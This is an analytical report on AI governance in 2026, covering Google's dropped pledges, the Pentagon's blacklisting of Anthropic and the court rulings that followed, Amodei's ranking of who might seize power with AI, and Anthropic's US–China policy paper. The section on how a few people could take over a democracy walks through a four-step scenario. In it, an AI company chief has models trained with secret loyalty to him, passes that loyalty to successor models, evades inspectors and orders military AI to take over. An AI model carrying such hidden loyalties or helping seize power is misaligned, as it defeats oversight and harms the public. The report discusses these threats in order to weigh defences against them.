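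They also argued that AI had become a general-purpose technology used by billions of people, and that the G7 and several democracies had published frameworks for it. In place of the list, Google promised to respect "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" and to ask whether each project's benefits substantially outweighed its risks. Google itself would make that judgement. The post mentions neither weapons nor surveillance, so a reader who didn't know the old principles would not learn that Google had dropped the pledges.

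The appeal to democratic leadership is a fair reason to reconsider Google's pledge on weapons, because democracies have to defend themselves and AI may become important in war. A flat ban is also hard to apply to a general-purpose model, which can summarise a list of targets as easily as a supply report. But neither reason explains why Google also dropped its pledge on surveillance, which ruled out only surveillance that violates international norms. A government that respects human rights should have no use for that kind of surveillance.

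The head of the Alphabet Workers Union, which represents some Google employees, complained that the company had not consulted its staff or the public. Human Rights Watch said the change showed why voluntary guidelines can't replace enforceable law. That seems right, since employees had pushed Google into making the pledges and nobody could stop it from withdrawing them.

A month after dropping the pledges, Google asked the government to keep its own guidelines for national security AI. The two decisions are consistent if the government, not its suppliers, should set limits on how the government uses AI. That approach works only as long as the government is willing to limit itself.

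### The Pentagon's demand and Anthropic's refusal

Judge Rita Lin recounted the history of Anthropic's dispute, mostly from uncontested facts, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. From March 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used a special version, Claude Gov. Anthropic's terms allowed the model to be used for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

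These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the limits. The Pentagon does not seem to have minded them at first. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million over two years.

In the autumn of 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's new platform for AI tools. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services allow "any lawful use".

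Anthropic defended the two limits in different ways. It objected to autonomous weapons because it thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to fight without human control, an objection that better technology could remove. It offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make such weapons more reliable, but the Pentagon did not accept. On surveillance, Amodei argued that AI makes things possible that "existing law was not written to address". American agencies can, for example, buy location records from data brokers without a warrant. Analysts could never study everyone's records by hand, but AI could combine them into a profile of each person, and an agency could do this while keeping a promise to obey the law.

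Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to all lawful uses. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk", a category Congress created for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude endangers national security and the second implies that Claude is essential to it.

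Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain label. He also barred every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic", which would have covered a contractor that used Claude only to answer customers' emails. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) that it had not yet heard directly from the Pentagon or the White House about the state of the talks.

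Hegseth formally made the designation on 3 March. The next morning his chief negotiator, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Michael had just called Anthropic a hostile party in an internal memo.

In announcing the ban, Trump and Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to dictate to the military. Neither mentioned China or any other foreign rival. Their decision to bar one of the strongest American developers from government work suggests that staying ahead of China was not their main concern. Anthropic's support for American leadership did not protect it when it disagreed with the government about domestic limits.

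### What OpenAI and Google agreed to

On the day of the ban, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. In a message to employees, Amodei called the safeguards in that deal "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying about them. He apologised for the message after it leaked, although Anthropic added that even OpenAI had later called the deal's announcement confusing.

In July, OpenAI published principles for its national security work. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI said its contracts ruled out mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes automated decisions and directing autonomous weapons. As written, these limits are at least as broad as the two Anthropic wanted to keep.

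It isn't clear why the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's limits. Hegseth may have objected less to Anthropic's limits than to its public criticism, as Lin later concluded. OpenAI's limits may also be weaker than they sound. If they forbid only what the law already forbids, they are compatible with Hegseth's demand and give the public little extra protection. Outsiders can't tell without the full contracts and some way to check how the Pentagon uses the models.

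GenAI.mil, the platform that Anthropic had been negotiating over, had already opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini model. By 11 September 2026 the Pentagon was close to moving all its classified AI work off Claude, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Anthropic's refusal therefore kept Claude out of whatever the Pentagon does next, but it could not stop the Pentagon from doing the same things with another company's model. Only a law or a limit shared by all the capable suppliers could do that.

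Some employees of OpenAI and Google, writing in a personal capacity, supported Anthropic in a brief, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. CCIA, the trade group that fought state AI laws, joined another brief supporting the company.

### Two courts and two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. The law at issue in California concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Challenges under the other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), go to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

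On 26 March Lin suspended the measures that Anthropic had challenged in California, including Trump's order to federal agencies and Hegseth's order to contractors. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the FASCSA designation. The judges compared a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with having courts manage how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

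In her final decision on 27 August, Lin ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, given it no chance to respond beforehand, and misused the supply chain law. In a memo that was important evidence, Michael had written that Anthropic's risk level had risen partly because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". He had also warned of hidden backdoors, but the government later conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. Government agencies had meanwhile begun to use Anthropic's newer model, Mythos. Lin did not order the Pentagon to buy from Anthropic, and said it could choose another supplier.

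The D.C. Circuit ruled the other way, two to one, on 25 September. The law firm Steptoe explains in *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) that the majority held that a supplier can be a risk under FASCSA without any bad intent, and that Hegseth only had to be reasonable in thinking Claude might fail during an operation. FASCSA's definition covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person", not just an adversary. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought FASCSA also required malicious intent. At the hearing in May, she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach by the government", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

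The majority's reasoning about the technology is partly plausible. Anthropic can't change a model already running on Pentagon computers, but it decides how to train the next one, and training affects which requests a model refuses. The majority's example was weaker. Claude had refused some questions from researchers at one agency, apparently the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but Lin noted in the ruling that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

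The two courts also disagreed about the government's motive. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the majority traced the designation to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term and found no connection with its advocacy on AI safety. That may explain why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but it doesn't explain the measures Lin considered nearly as well. Those extended to companies and agencies with no military use for Claude, including the nuclear regulator, which went beyond what the Pentagon needed to avoid an unreliable weapon.

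Because the D.C. Circuit's ruling does not depend on hostility, it could affect many other companies. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggests that the government can now use the law against American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

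On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing, saying the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably grant the rehearing, because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in early December. Until the court acts, the FASCSA designation remains in force, while Lin's injunction blocks the wider bans.

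Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business. It raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, according to the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A company of that size can afford to lose the Pentagon as a customer and spend months in court, whereas a small contractor with the same objection would probably have signed.

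### Should a company set limits on an elected government?

Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people would decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". This is a serious objection for anyone who worries about the power of AI companies. If an army depends on a company's model, the company's terms of use can limit national policy even though nobody voted for those terms. A company that can forbid mass surveillance could also forbid the use of its model to defend an ally, or allow a use only for governments it likes.

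After Lin's ruling, Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, made a more careful version of this argument. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier that sells the military something it depends on and then "reserves control over lawful military uses". Michael claimed that Anthropic wanted this control. He testified that its leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for permission to go beyond one of the limits.

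Anthropic replied that operational decisions belong to the military, that no private company should take part in them, and that its two exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas". With a general limit of this kind, the customer knows before signing what the product is not for, while a right to approve missions would let the company interfere during a war. This distinction is reasonable, but a phone call to request an exception would make it less clear. If Michael's account is right, a flat prohibition would have been better, because the Pentagon could at least have planned around it.

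Anthropic's best answer to Hegseth's objection is that the Pentagon could buy from someone else, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. Anthropic could refuse certain uses of its own product, as most sellers can before they sign a contract, but it could not veto what the military did. This answer depends on competition. If only one company could make a sufficiently capable model, that company could decide the matter for the whole country by refusing, and the objection would be much stronger.

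The government's "lawful" standard is also less democratic than it sounds, because the administration's own lawyers initially decide what is lawful, often in secret. A court may never hear about a surveillance programme, and Congress may not have considered what AI makes possible. The president and his defence secretary are also only part of an elected government, and Congress had not voted to let the Pentagon watch Americans with AI when Anthropic refused.

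Amodei argued in an interview on 28 February that Congress should set the limits (The Singju Post, 2026). OpenAI also says it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses, and wrote that companies should "help inform those decisions, not make them alone". Legislation seems the right long-term answer to Hegseth, since a statute would bind every supplier and every administration. A contract clause is a weak substitute, but until Congress passes a statute, the only alternative is whatever the administration thinks the law permits.

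A company's refusal is also easier to defend for surveillance than for weapons. Generals know more than Anthropic about how to fight, though Anthropic may know more about when Claude makes mistakes. Mass surveillance of citizens, by contrast, gives a government power over the people who are supposed to be able to remove it, and having won an election is not a good reason to let a government make itself harder to vote out.

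### Palantir and what Anthropic's limits leave out

Amodei wrote in January 2026 that democracies should not use AI in ways that make them more like their autocratic enemies. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* argues that Anthropic may be helping them do exactly that. Claude reaches classified government networks partly through Palantir, a data-analysis company. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that deports people from the United States, uses Palantir to track down migrants. The Decoder accepts that this does not fundamentally contradict Amodei's limits, but says that Anthropic's products "could help strengthen autocracy at home".

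The Decoder gives no evidence that ICE used Claude for this. Palantir has many customers, and working with it on military systems is not the same as working for ICE. But because Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude, it can't easily reassure anyone about its government work. It can point to its contracts, but beyond that it has to trust its partners and customers.

Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans, but a system that finds particular migrants might count as neither "mass" surveillance nor surveillance of "Americans", and it could still frighten a large part of the population. A president could also respect both of Anthropic's limits and still use Claude to target political opponents one at a time. People abroad get even less protection, since Anthropic's terms allowed foreign intelligence work and cyberattacks. Adevărul, citing Al Jazeera, writes that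 the US military reportedly used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro.

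## Amodei's 2026 ranking of who might seize power with AI

On 26 January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), an essay about the dangers of AI. Much of it is about dangers such as AI that escapes human control, biological weapons and mass unemployment, but one part covers the misuse of AI to seize power. There he named four groups that worried him, including AI companies, and ranked them by severity. This ranking is the clearest counterexample to the claim that developers warn only about foreign rivals.

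Amodei asked readers to imagine 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing somewhere in the world around 2027 and working ten times as fast as everyone else. He wrote that if one country's military owned the AI equivalent and other countries had nothing like it, the result would be like "a war between humans and mice".

### Four tools of control

Amodei thought AI would free dictators from depending on people who might refuse their orders. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how humans could slowly lose influence to AI, adds that a government normally has to avoid antagonising its soldiers and police, because they might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. A government that automated its security forces would have less to fear from them.

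Amodei described four ways of using AI that could help someone take power or keep it permanently. One is fully autonomous weapons, which he imagined as millions or billions of armed drones, each carrying powerful AI and all coordinated by an even more powerful system. The drones might defeat any army in the world, and could also suppress dissent by following every citizen.

Powerful AI could also be used for surveillance. It could probably break into any computer system, then read and make sense of the world's electronic communications. A government could use it to list everyone who disagreed with it, including people who had never openly said so, and to break up opposition groups before they grew.

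AI could also produce far more effective propaganda. Amodei pointed out that some people already develop delusions or romantic attachments while using chatbots. An AI agent that someone used every day for years would accumulate detailed knowledge of that person, and its owner could use the agent to shape all of that person's opinions. He thought this might amount to brainwashing many people, perhaps most. However, the cases he mentioned involve particular users and don't show that anyone could steer a whole population.

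Finally, a leader could ask AI for strategic advice. Amodei called such an adviser a "virtual Bismarck", after the statesman who unified Germany. It would plan diplomacy, war and economic policy, and work out how best to use the other tools.

Amodei did not want to ban all these uses of AI, since drones have been essential to Ukraine's defence and democracies also need good strategy. But he thought these uses tend to favour autocracies.

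Amodei also answered two objections. The first was that nuclear weapons would deter a conqueror, however good its AI. He replied that AI might find nuclear submarines or disable the satellites that detect launches, and that a country taken over through surveillance and propaganda might never have a clear moment to retaliate. The second was that defences would improve along with attacks. He thought this would require comparably powerful AI, which the defenders might not have, because each generation of AI can help build the next and the leader may keep extending its lead. In 2024 he had expected this feedback loop to matter less than people might imagine, but he now wrote that the world must make sure an authoritarian country does not reach it first.

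### Who worries him, and why

Amodei said he worried about whoever has the most access to AI, already has the most political power, or has a history of repression. He put the Chinese Communist Party first because it combines all three. China is second to the United States in AI and the country most likely to overtake it, and its government already uses AI surveillance, including against the Uyghurs. He thought a totalitarian state run with AI might be the default outcome within China, whose people would be the most likely victims.

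Democracies that lead in AI came second. Amodei wanted them to have military AI because he saw no other way to resist autocracies. Laws and norms normally stop a democracy's army and intelligence agencies from turning on its own people. In the United States, for example, the Fourth Amendment restricts searches, and the Posse Comitatus Act restricts the use of the army to enforce the law. A leader who needs only a few people to operate AI tools may be able to get around such safeguards, and Amodei noted that some democracies were already letting them erode. He compared democracies to an immune system, which people need to fight disease but can also attack the body.

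Amodei placed other non-democratic countries with large data centres third. Most of them have no company that can build a frontier model, so he considered them much less dangerous than China. But foreign companies have built data centres in some of them, and a government could seize one and use the AI running there.

Amodei ranked AI companies fourth, and admitted this was "somewhat awkward" for him to say. They control large data centres, train the best models and know most about using them. Some are in daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people, whom they could try to brainwash through their products. He ranked them last because they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, and because much of what they would need to do to seize power would be illegal or look very suspicious.

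A month later he told a podcast host that he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with the concentration of power in the industry. Fortune (2026) quotes him saying this concentration had happened "almost overnight, almost by accident".

### Whether his remedies fit the dangers

The table sorts Amodei's proposals by the group they concern. "Binding law" means a proposal would need a law, whether or not one exists yet.

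| Group | What Amodei proposed | Kind of remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese Communist Party | Stop selling it chips, chipmaking tools and data centres | Government action, through export controls that bind sellers |
| Chinese Communist Party and other autocracies | Supply AI to democracies' armed forces and intelligence agencies | Government action, with willing companies |
| All governments, especially autocracies | Create an international taboo on the worst abuses, and perhaps treat some as crimes against humanity | Government action, or binding law if countries agree |
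| Democracies leading in AI | Rule out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda, with new civil liberties laws or perhaps a constitutional amendment | Binding law |
| Democracies leading in AI | Scrutinise autonomous weapons and AI strategy closely, perhaps through branches of government other than the executive | Government action |
| Other autocracies with large data centres | Be cautious about building very large data centres there | Voluntary restraint, unless export rules apply |
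| AI companies | Promise not to stockpile military hardware, let individuals use large amounts of computing power without accountability, or use products for propaganda | Voluntary promise |
| AI companies | Watch them and their ties to government carefully | Unclear, because he did not say who would watch or with what powers |
| AI companies | Adopt progressive taxes, either general or aimed at AI companies in particular | Binding law, mainly meant to reduce inequality |

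Amodei's red lines for democracies are the most important change from his earlier writing. He called domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda "entirely illegitimate" and did not trust existing law to prevent them. He wrote that the US government could probably record every conversation in public places without violating the constitution, but until now could not have sorted through the recordings. AI could transcribe them and work out the political loyalties of much of the population. He was less strict about autonomous weapons. He mainly feared that with too few "fingers on the button", one person or a handful could command a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

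Amodei's warning about AI companies is much better than his remedy, although Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommends the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings. Amodei wrote that ordinary corporate governance, which exists to protect shareholders and prevent fraud, was unlikely to be adequate for these companies, but he then suggested promises that companies might make part of their corporate governance. If an executive broke such a promise, the people responsible for enforcing it might depend on that executive, and outsiders might not find out.

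Amodei reasoned differently about biological weapons. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping people make them, and in some models the filters account for close to 5 per cent of the cost of answering users. He worried that competitors would remove such filters to save money, and concluded that no single company's voluntary actions could solve the problem and that governments might have to step in. Competition is less likely to erode a promise not to seize power, because keeping it requires little of a company in ordinary times. But the promise matters only when someone at the company is tempted to break it, and it offers little protection in that situation.

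Quartz notes that AI companies are in a commercial race and that none is in a position to police itself. Amodei mostly agreed, since he supported laws requiring large developers to publish information about their safety work. Two such laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. Legislators could turn one of the promises Amodei suggested into a rule by requiring companies to report who inside them uses very large amounts of computing power and for what purpose.

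Amodei might object that regulations often backfire, and that governments should start with limited rules until there is stronger evidence of danger. No AI company has tried to take over a country, but no democratic government has used powerful AI to do so either, and he was still willing to consider amending the constitution to prevent that.

In *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, published on the law and national security website Lawfare, Frazier (2026) largely welcomes Amodei's preference for narrow rules but notes that he has a large financial stake in the outcome. Frazier warns that high compliance costs and vague safety standards can favour established companies and so concentrate power further. He adds that start-ups doubt whether the revenue exemptions protect them. These concerns are a good reason to avoid broad rules for all AI products, but they are a weaker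 objection to a rule about who may use enormous amounts of computing power, because only the largest companies have that much.

### How a few people could take over a democracy

In April 2025, nine months before Amodei's essay, *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examined how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize a state. The paper considers AI far more capable than the AI of 2025. Such AI would be better than top human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking, and could control robots able to replace soldiers.

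They also estimated how much AI labour one company might command by 2030. The largest might have enough chips for about 10^23 operations a second, while estimates for the human brain run from 10^13 to 10^17. If AI used computation as efficiently as the brain, the company could run between a million and ten billion AIs, each doing an expert's work day and night. Even a million expert workers who never refuse an order would give their owner a great deal of power.

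More than 200 coups succeeded worldwide between 1950 and 2010. Coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be too. An army of machines would instead follow whatever its designers built into it. A plotter would need to control only part of the army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units stayed out.

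A president or prime minister trying to seize power could start with the legal authority they already have. Heads of state are often formally in charge of the armed forces, so they have a respectable reason to want military AI to obey them. They could argue that a machine should not decide whether an order is lawful, and in a war or an emergency they could demand that it be deployed quickly, without the usual checks. They could also replace officials with AI that never refuses or leaks, and use it to enforce rarely enforced laws against their opponents. If they then gave an order that human soldiers would have rejected, there might be few people left who could refuse.

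The head of an AI company has no army, so Davidson and colleagues describe a different route:

1. AI becomes good enough to do the company's research, and the chief executive replaces most human researchers with systems that answer only to him.
2. He tells these systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Those models pass the loyalty on when they build later models.
3. The armed forces buy AI that the company's systems designed. Their inspectors find nothing, because they have weaker AI than the company does or can't see how it trained the models.
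4. The chief executive orders the military systems to take over.

An executive with a large enough lead might instead hack the army's machines, or use automated factories to build weapons in secret. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on AI that companies use internally before or instead of releasing it, describes a similar danger if an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to a new model.

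These are all scenarios, and the fact that two groups of researchers describe the same plot doesn't make it more likely. Davidson and colleagues say it would currently be very hard to secretly build a hidden loyalty into a major model, because doing so would take a lot of technical work and the deception that developers can train into models today is easy to detect. Detection methods may also improve. Davidson and colleagues don't say how many leaders would attempt a coup, but they think some might start with modest ambitions and seize power only when an easy opportunity appeared.

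Their remedies for companies are much stricter than Amodei's. They want outside auditors to examine models, training data and code for secret loyalties. Companies would log how their staff use the most powerful systems, require several people to approve large computing projects, and maintain security that even the most senior executives could not bypass. Governments would require these measures through laws and purchasing contracts. Amodei's suggested promises about weapons and computing power address some of the same routes to power, but they include no outside check. He also did not discuss secret loyalties when he wrote about AI companies seizing power.

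### Whether the order is right

To rule the United States, China's leader would have to overtake American AI, even though China is several years behind in producing advanced chips, then turn that lead into military superiority and overcome the American nuclear deterrent. A US president already commands the armed forces but would have to get past courts, Congress and any soldiers who refused orders. An executive at a leading AI company already has the best models but would have to gain control of enough force. The two Americans seem to have less left to do, particularly once the armed forces depend on AI. That doesn't make them more likely to try, since most presidents and executives may not want to.

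In China, the Communist Party already rules and needs no coup, so AI would only have to make its control harder to escape. Amodei was therefore right to put the party first if the question is where AI is most likely to strengthen a dictatorship. His order is less convincing as a ranking of who might end democracy in the country that leads in AI. He used one list for both questions and did not explain how he weighed access to AI against political power and past repression.

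The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported Amodei's proposed ban on chip sales, thought it "curious" that AI companies came fourth, behind autocracies other than China. Amodei worried less about those autocracies than about China because they do not develop frontier AI, so by that reasoning AI companies, which do, should rank higher. Having an army and a police force might matter more, but a government that seized a data centre would have a limited supply of chips and could not build better models, while a leading company could keep improving its own.

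The companies also matter more if Amodei is right about AI that builds better AI. He wrote that Claude was already speeding up Anthropic's research, and that within a year or two one generation of AI might build the next by itself. If so, the first people to control that process will work at a company, and whether they answer to anyone else will matter as much as which country they live in.

Companies might also gain power without a coup. Elsewhere in the essay, Amodei feared that a few very rich people could control government policy. He thought AI and related companies might earn around $3 trillion a year. Human labour is worth about $60 trillion a year worldwide, so a company could earn that much by supplying a quarter of it at a fifth of the cost. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that leading AI companies could make a temporary advantage permanent by filing huge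 numbers of patents or shaping regulation. Much of this would be legal, so Amodei's main reason for ranking companies last would not apply.

Mowshowitz also doubted that AI favours autocracy as such. He argued that democracy will lose its foundations once the state no longer needs ordinary people to work, fight or administer. Any government with enough AI could then ignore its citizens, whatever its constitution says. He added that the United States is probably the country most likely to use AI to impose its will on others. That is plausible while it leads in AI, but a country can dominate others and remain a democracy at home.

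A president and an AI company could also act together, each supplying what the other lacks. Amodei recognised part of this problem when he complained that technology companies had become reluctant to criticise the US government while the government supported extreme opposition to regulation. He wanted limits on the ties between the two. When the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Claude the following month, Anthropic refused, but a president who wants to misuse AI needs only one capable company to agree.

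Davidson and colleagues point out that whoever seized power in the country leading in AI might go on to dominate the rest of the world. The further ahead that country was, the harder it would be for others to resist. The chip controls and military AI that Amodei favoured would therefore make a coup in the United States more dangerous if they kept it ahead. He acknowledged that the tools democracies need against autocracies could create tyranny at home, so he wanted to supply them "carefully and within limits". But he did not make supplying them conditional on those limits being in place. Anthropic was already selling AI to American defence and intelligence agencies, although Congress had not passed the surveillance law he wanted.

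## Anthropic's 2026 paper on US and Chinese leadership in 2028

Anthropic published the policy paper *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership* on 14 May 2026, less than four months after its CEO, Dario Amodei, ranked AI companies among the groups that might seize power. The paper is almost entirely about China. When it came out, Trump was in China and Congress was debating chip exports. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* calls the timing no coincidence.

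### Two futures, four fronts and three requests

In Anthropic's first scenario, the US government acts in time. By 2028 the best American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's, and the lead is growing. Most of the world uses American AI, Chinese companies sell theirs to a few autocracies, and the United States can press China to cooperate on AI governance and trade. In the second scenario, the US government does too little, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China uses AI more effectively than the United States does, including in its army, while Huawei and Alibaba data centres supply poorer countries with AI that is cheap and good enough.

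In the second future, the gap between the best American and Chinese models would hardly have changed since May 2026, when Anthropic thought American models were "at least several months" ahead. The introduction mentions the more alarming possibility of Chinese companies "even overtaking America", which doesn't happen in the scenario itself.

Anthropic expects the US and China to compete on four fronts: intelligence (who builds the most capable models), domestic adoption, global distribution, and resilience (who stays politically stable while AI changes the economy). It considers intelligence the most important. It dislikes the word "race" because the competition has no finish line. But it expects AI to do more and more AI research, turning an advantage in computing power into a durable lead, a view close to the dominance doctrine.

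To bring about the first scenario, Anthropic supports three kinds of policy:

1. Tighter chip controls. The government would spend more on catching smugglers, stop Chinese companies from using restricted chips in foreign data centres, and close gaps in the rules on chipmaking equipment.
2. Action against distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs in order to copy its abilities. Congress could make clear that covert distillation campaigns are illegal, and help American developers share information about them.
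3. Promotion of American AI abroad, which the Trump administration had already begun.

The three policies would weaken Anthropic's competitors, protect its most valuable product and bring it more foreign customers. They would also reduce chip companies' sales. None of them would limit Anthropic's power over Americans.

Tarun Chhabra, the company's head of national security, had made much the same case to a Senate subcommittee on 2 December 2025. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) conceded that China was far ahead in electricity, having added more than ten times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2024. He thought Washington could still use chips to hold China back. He opposed selling China the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip, and compared looser controls to letting China into the World Trade Organization. The administration approved H200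 sales to China six days after his testimony.

Chhabra also wanted America and its allies to agree on voluntary standards for trusted AI, which might include testing models before release and publishing the results. He expected the standards to make allies prefer American models, so the proposal involved little sacrifice. Still, it was his only request about the safety of developers' own models, and it is not among the three policies in the May paper.

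In September 2025, Anthropic stopped serving companies majority-owned by Chinese firms, wherever they were based. It did so on its own and at a cost in revenue. Chhabra asked Washington to consider applying the same restriction to the whole sector. A company that cared only about revenue would not have gone first, but a general rule would also stop competitors from picking up the customers Anthropic had turned away.

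### How far ahead America is

Anthropic's case depends mainly on computing power. It wrote that Huawei would produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent as much in 2027. These figures match McGuire's in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations. He multiplied the performance of each company's chips by the number it would make, assuming that Huawei would make two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. That is double his median assumption, under which Huawei would produce 1 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2027, so Anthropic used the estimate more generous to China. Epoch AI, a research organisation, separately expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it lacks high-bandwidth memory.

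But China can also buy, smuggle or rent American chips, so comparing two manufacturers exaggerates the gap between the countries. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimated that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, about a threefold lead, or a larger one after adjusting for chip quality. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* puts China's share of the world's AI computing power at about 15 per cent and the United States' share at about 75 per cent, a fivefold lead. Anthropic cites a study that projects an elevenfold lead if Washington tightens the controls. The think tank IFP estimates a lead of 21 to 49 times, but it counts only chips made in 2026 and assumes no exports or smuggling.

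Anthropic did not explain how it arrived at a lead of 12 to 24 months. Amodei's 2025 estimate that costs fall fourfold each year allows a rough check, assuming that both countries use their chips in the same way and that neither copies the other. By that estimate, an elevenfold lead in computing power would equal a lead of about 21 months, a fivefold lead 14 months, and a threefold lead between nine and ten. The target is therefore plausible if the controls work as well as Anthropic hopes.

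Estimates of the actual gap in 2026 are mostly shorter. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, put the gap at six to nine months in June, while Stanford's AI Index suggested that Chinese models had largely closed it. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts Chinese models "several months or more" behind. If America has five times China's computing power, China is doing better than one would expect from its chips alone.

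Anthropic says that Chinese companies get around export controls and copy American models. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. The *Financial Times* reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on restricted chips in South-East Asian data centres. Anthropic classed this as "illicit and evasive" access, but admitted that export law doesn't cover renting chips remotely.

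US government decisions may affect China's access to chips more than smuggling does. IFP (2026) estimated that the rule allowing H200 sales could let China buy up to a million chips, with about four times the computing power of the chips China could make itself that year. On 16 November the US government said it would further restrict China's access to advanced chips, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Anthropic wanted tighter controls, although chip controls had many other supporters.

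### Repression and unsafe models

Anthropic's evidence of repression is solid. Chinese security agencies have used facial recognition, biometric data and communications surveillance in Xinjiang on a scale that human officers alone could not manage. Anthropic also wrote that China had sold such technology to other autocracies, and that its army was buying DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

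Anthropic reported that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025, and that none had disclosed tests of whether their models would help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also cited a finding by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests under a common technique for bypassing safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models.

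Chinese developers do seem to be worse on safety, on average. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, none of the Chinese companies that signed the safety commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit had fulfilled them, though compliance elsewhere was patchy too. There are signs of change. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* covered a staged release of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 in September 2026 and, in October, new curbs on using Kimi, another Chinese model, for cyberattacks.

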